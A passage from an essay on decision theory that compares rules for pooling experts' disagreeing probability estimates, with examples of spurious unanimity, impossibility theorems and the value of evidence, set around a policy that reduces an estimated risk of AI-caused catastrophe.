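Dietrich and List argue that the right rule depends on the purpose of the combined opinion and the information behind it. If a public body wants a fair compromise among its advisers, linear pooling with equal weights has a procedural justification, even if some advisers are more competent than others. A decision-maker who wants the most accurate probability should instead ask what each expert knows.

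| What the estimates represent | Rule | Combined risk | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three opinions that deserve equal say | linear | 20.5% | adopt |
| Different readings of the same evidence | geometric | 4.1% | reject |
| Separate evidence, all starting from 1% | multiplicative | 43% | adopt |
| Separate evidence, all starting from 10% | multiplicative | 0.6% | reject |
| Rival models, equally credible, one of them right | linear | 20.5% | adopt |

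The result of the multiplicative rule again depends on the probability the experts started from. If everyone started at 1%, the expert who still says 1% found no net evidence either way, the one at 0.5% found evidence that halves the odds, and the one at 60% found evidence that multiplies them by almost 150. If everyone started at 10%, the experts at 1% and 0.5% both found strong evidence against the catastrophe.

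Dietrich and List have no separate category for rival models, and they hold that linear pooling has no justification as a way of tracking the evidence. That claim seems too strong, given cases like the two Cambridges. The geometric rule makes more sense if the experts use roughly the same model but judge the details differently.

The number of experts on each side can also change the result. If ten more experts joined the panel and all said 1%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 5.5% and the decision-maker would reject the policy. That is reasonable if each of them reached 1% independently, but not if they all relied on the same analysis. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, group experts with similar views as part of combining their judgements. Their model is more elaborate than an average, but simply giving each of the two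 camps half the weight would put the risk at about 30%.

They also report that Cooke's performance weighting often gives all the weight to one expert. On this panel, the combined risk would then be 0.5%, 1% or 60%, and the experts' answers to a dozen or so calibration questions about other matters could determine whether to adopt the policy.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far, the experts have supplied the probabilities and the decision-maker the values. Committees and governments often have to combine people's values as well. One possible requirement is the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can prefer the same option for opposite reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity.

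In his example, an international organization offers to build a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The others want to preserve that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience, so everyone wants the bridge. The table adds illustrative numbers for how much each group values the outcomes, relative to not building and on a shared scale.

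| | Modernizers | Traditionalists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the bridge transforms the country | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Value if it does | +4 | −8 | −2 |
| Value if it only adds convenience | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Expected value of building | +3.6 | +1 | −0.5 |

Both groups favour the bridge, but someone who averages their probabilities and their values separately would reject it. Pooling the probabilities with the geometric mean of odds wouldn't help, because that also gives 50%. Each group favours the bridge because it multiplies its own probability by its own value. The people who expect the transformation are also the ones who want it, and averaging separately discards that connection.

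Mongin argues that because the citizens' reasons conflict, the organization can't use their agreement as a reason to build and has to judge for itself who is right. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea. He treats democratic legitimacy as a separate matter. Citizens who vote for a bridge may be entitled to it whatever their reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a more extreme example. Two gentlemen are about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, a duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will die, so the average value of the duel is −2 whoever wins, and no way of pooling their probabilities can change that.

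### Why averaging beliefs and values is hard

Several theorems show that this conflict is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They also required the procedure to adopt any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. The only procedures that satisfy these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member. Mongin describes a related theorem in which the group must maximize expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. Depending on how strictly the group must respect those preferences, either one member dictates its beliefs or values, or no procedure meets both requirements.

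These results concern groups whose members can disagree about values as well as probabilities. A single decision-maker can still combine three experts' estimates of one risk and apply her own values. If the experts shared her values and agreed on whether to adopt a policy, any combined estimate between 0.5% and 60% would lead to the same advice, because the policy's net benefit rises steadily with the risk.

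The usual solution for a group with different values is to respect unanimity only when it isn't spurious. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to be indifferent between two options if all its members are indifferent and agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's probabilities and values must then each be a weighted sum of its members'. The requirement doesn't apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win.

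The logarithmic pool violates this condition when the experts disagree about causes. In the earlier example, one expert gives a 9% chance of extinction from AI and 1% from a pathogen, and the other gives the reverse. Suppose a policy halves the total risk and breaks even when that risk is 10%. Both experts are indifferent to it, but the logarithmic pool gives a total risk of 6.2%, which is too low to justify the policy. If the policy cost slightly less, both experts would favour it, but the pooled risk would still be too low to justify it.

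Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, would not count this against the logarithmic pool. He argues that agreement can be indirectly spurious, when people agree on one probability only because their disagreements about others cancel out. Here, the two experts agree on 10% but disagree completely about where the danger lies. He therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about the probability of every event. He also requires it to update its preferences by Bayes' rule, and proves that a group that meets both requirements must average values arithmetically and probabilities geometrically.

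His own version of the duel shows what goes wrong otherwise. The group's average values make fighting worthwhile only if the first gentleman has more than an 80% chance of winning. Averaging the two men's probabilities gives him a 50% chance. Both men then learn that his opponent doesn't have a superior weapon. The group gets 72% and refuses to fight if it averages their updated probabilities, but gets 83% and fights if it updates its original average. The geometric rule gives slightly over 80% in either order.

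As with the near miss, the group could also remove this inconsistency by giving more weight to whoever predicted the evidence better. Dietrich notes that weights based only on the members' current opinions can't do this unless one member gets all the weight. So his result favours the geometric rule for groups that forget how well each member predicted the evidence.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two possible states, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe. Learning that an event occurred then either adds no information or settles the question, so Bayesian updating doesn't usefully constrain the rule. The theorem does apply once the group distinguishes between different causes or dates of catastrophe.

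*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, which counts unanimity only if a single shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails because the two men can't both have a better than five in six chance of winning. With the numbers above, the bridge passes because both groups would still want it if everyone thought the chance of transformation was 10%. The bridge fails under averaging but passes this test, so excluding spurious unanimity isn't enough to settle what a group should do.

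A decision-maker may not be bound by experts' agreement even when it is not spurious. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker whose experts all value a risky option at 100, but based on different beliefs. Because their beliefs differ, she doubts their expertise and takes a safe option instead. The two experts who agree on a 10% risk of extinction might raise the same doubt. If each has overlooked the danger that the other sees, the true risk could be well above 10%.

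### Letting the group withhold judgement

A group could also keep a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good throughout the range. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, reports a theorem by Danan and colleagues about such groups. If the members' values differ enough and the group respects every unanimous preference, its range must lie within the range of every member whose preferences count. Suppose the sceptics consider anything from 0.1% to 3% possible, and the alarmed members anything from 30% to 80%. These ranges don't overlap, so the group has to ignore at least one member's preferences.

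Nakamura extends the theorem to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. If no probability distribution is among the most plausible for everyone, the group still has to ignore someone, even if their ranges overlap and their views are otherwise very similar.

Danan and colleagues also found that a weaker unanimity condition allows the group a wider range of beliefs. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the group's beliefs must then stay within the span of its members' beliefs. For the three experts, that span runs from 0.5% to 60%, which includes the break-even risk of 9.5%, so the group would favor neither adopting the policy nor rejecting it. This represents the experts' disagreement accurately but doesn't settle the decision.

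### Choosing without an average

The simplest alternative is to report the camps separately. At a risk of 0.5% or 1%, adopting the policy loses about 0.046 of the value of a good future, while at 60% it gains 0.265. These figures and the break-even risk give the decision-maker far more information than a single number would, but she still has to choose.

A decision-maker using a worst-case rule calculates each option's expected value under every estimate and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Both expected values are lowest at the 60% estimate, where adopting the policy is worth 0.665 and rejecting it is worth 0.4, so adopting it is the better choice under this rule.

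A least-regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the better one under each estimate, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adopting the policy falls short by at most 0.047, if the risk is 0.5%, and rejecting it by at most 0.265, if the risk is 60%, so this rule also favours adopting it.

The two rules agree here because the policy is cheap. They come apart if the policy makes a good future much less valuable.

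| Rule | Risk it acts on | Largest loss of value it accepts for halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| Least regret | 30.25% | 17.8% |
| Worst case | 60% | 42.9% |

The main objection to these alternatives, shown in the middle column, is that they also weight the experts, but less visibly. In this choice, the worst-case rule gives all the weight to the alarmed expert. The least-regret rule gives half to the highest estimate and half to the lowest, because the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss exactly when the policy is worthwhile at the midpoint of those estimates. The expert who says 1% has no influence on either rule, and neither would a thousand more who said the same. Whoever chooses the panel could therefore control the result, since adding a single expert who said 99%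 would raise the worst-case figure to 99% and the least-regret figure to almost 50%.

A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that these weights express caution, not belief, because they change with the options and so can't come from a single probability. Suppose the decision-maker can choose between a prize worth 1 if the catastrophe happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The worst-case rule values the first at 0.005 and the second at 0.4, but if both values came from a single probability, they would add up to 1.

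The reply is correct, but it has a drawback. If she considered the prizes separately, she would trade each for slightly more than its worst-case value and so give up a certain 1 for about 0.41. She could avoid this by considering them together. A decision-maker with no basis at all for weighting the experts might accept such a rule, but few people are in that position. If someone would refuse to give up 40% of a good future's value just because one expert in three is alarmed, they already have an opinion about how much weight that expert deserves.

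### Paying for evidence that separates the camps

Some of the evidence may already be available, because the experts may not have told each other what they know. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds mostly black balls. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and say privately how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If a tenth of the balls are white and both people drew a white one, both will say 10%. An observer who hears both answers can work out that two white balls were drawn, so the total is certainly even. The two people would work this out too if they heard each other's answers.

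Hartley and French mention a school of thought whose members would replace pooling with this kind of exchange, in which the experts agree on a single body of evidence and apply Bayes' theorem to it item by item. That may work for private observations, but it is less promising when experts disagree about how to interpret evidence that everyone has seen. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued for months and hardly changed one another's minds.

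New evidence could still be very valuable. Suppose the decision-maker thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, and she could learn from a study which one is. If she decides without the study, she adopts the policy and the expected value is 0.853. The study would let her adopt the policy only if the alarmed expert is right, which raises the expected value to 0.883. The study is therefore worth 0.031, about 3% of the value of a good future.

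The study would also be valuable to someone who rejects the policy. If she gives the alarmed expert a weight of 5.6%, which puts the overall risk at 4.1%, the study is worth 0.015 to her because it might show that she should adopt the policy. She couldn't see that possibility from the 4.1% alone, which is a good reason to keep the separate estimates after combining them.

If the decision-maker started with equal weights, a study that identifies the right camp 80% of the time would be worth about 0.007, less than a quarter as much as a perfect study. A reassuring result would cut the alarmed expert's weight from a third to a ninth. That is below the 15% needed to justify the policy, so she would reject the policy.

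Even 80% reliability may be out of reach for now, since the short-term questions in the adversarial collaboration on AI could be expected to narrow the gap only a little. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous if the alarmed expert is right, because part of the risk may fall within the waiting period. If the policy's 5% loss is reversible, the decision-maker can adopt the policy now and repeal it after a reassuring result. If the loss is permanent, she has to compare the danger of waiting with the chance that the study would change her mind.
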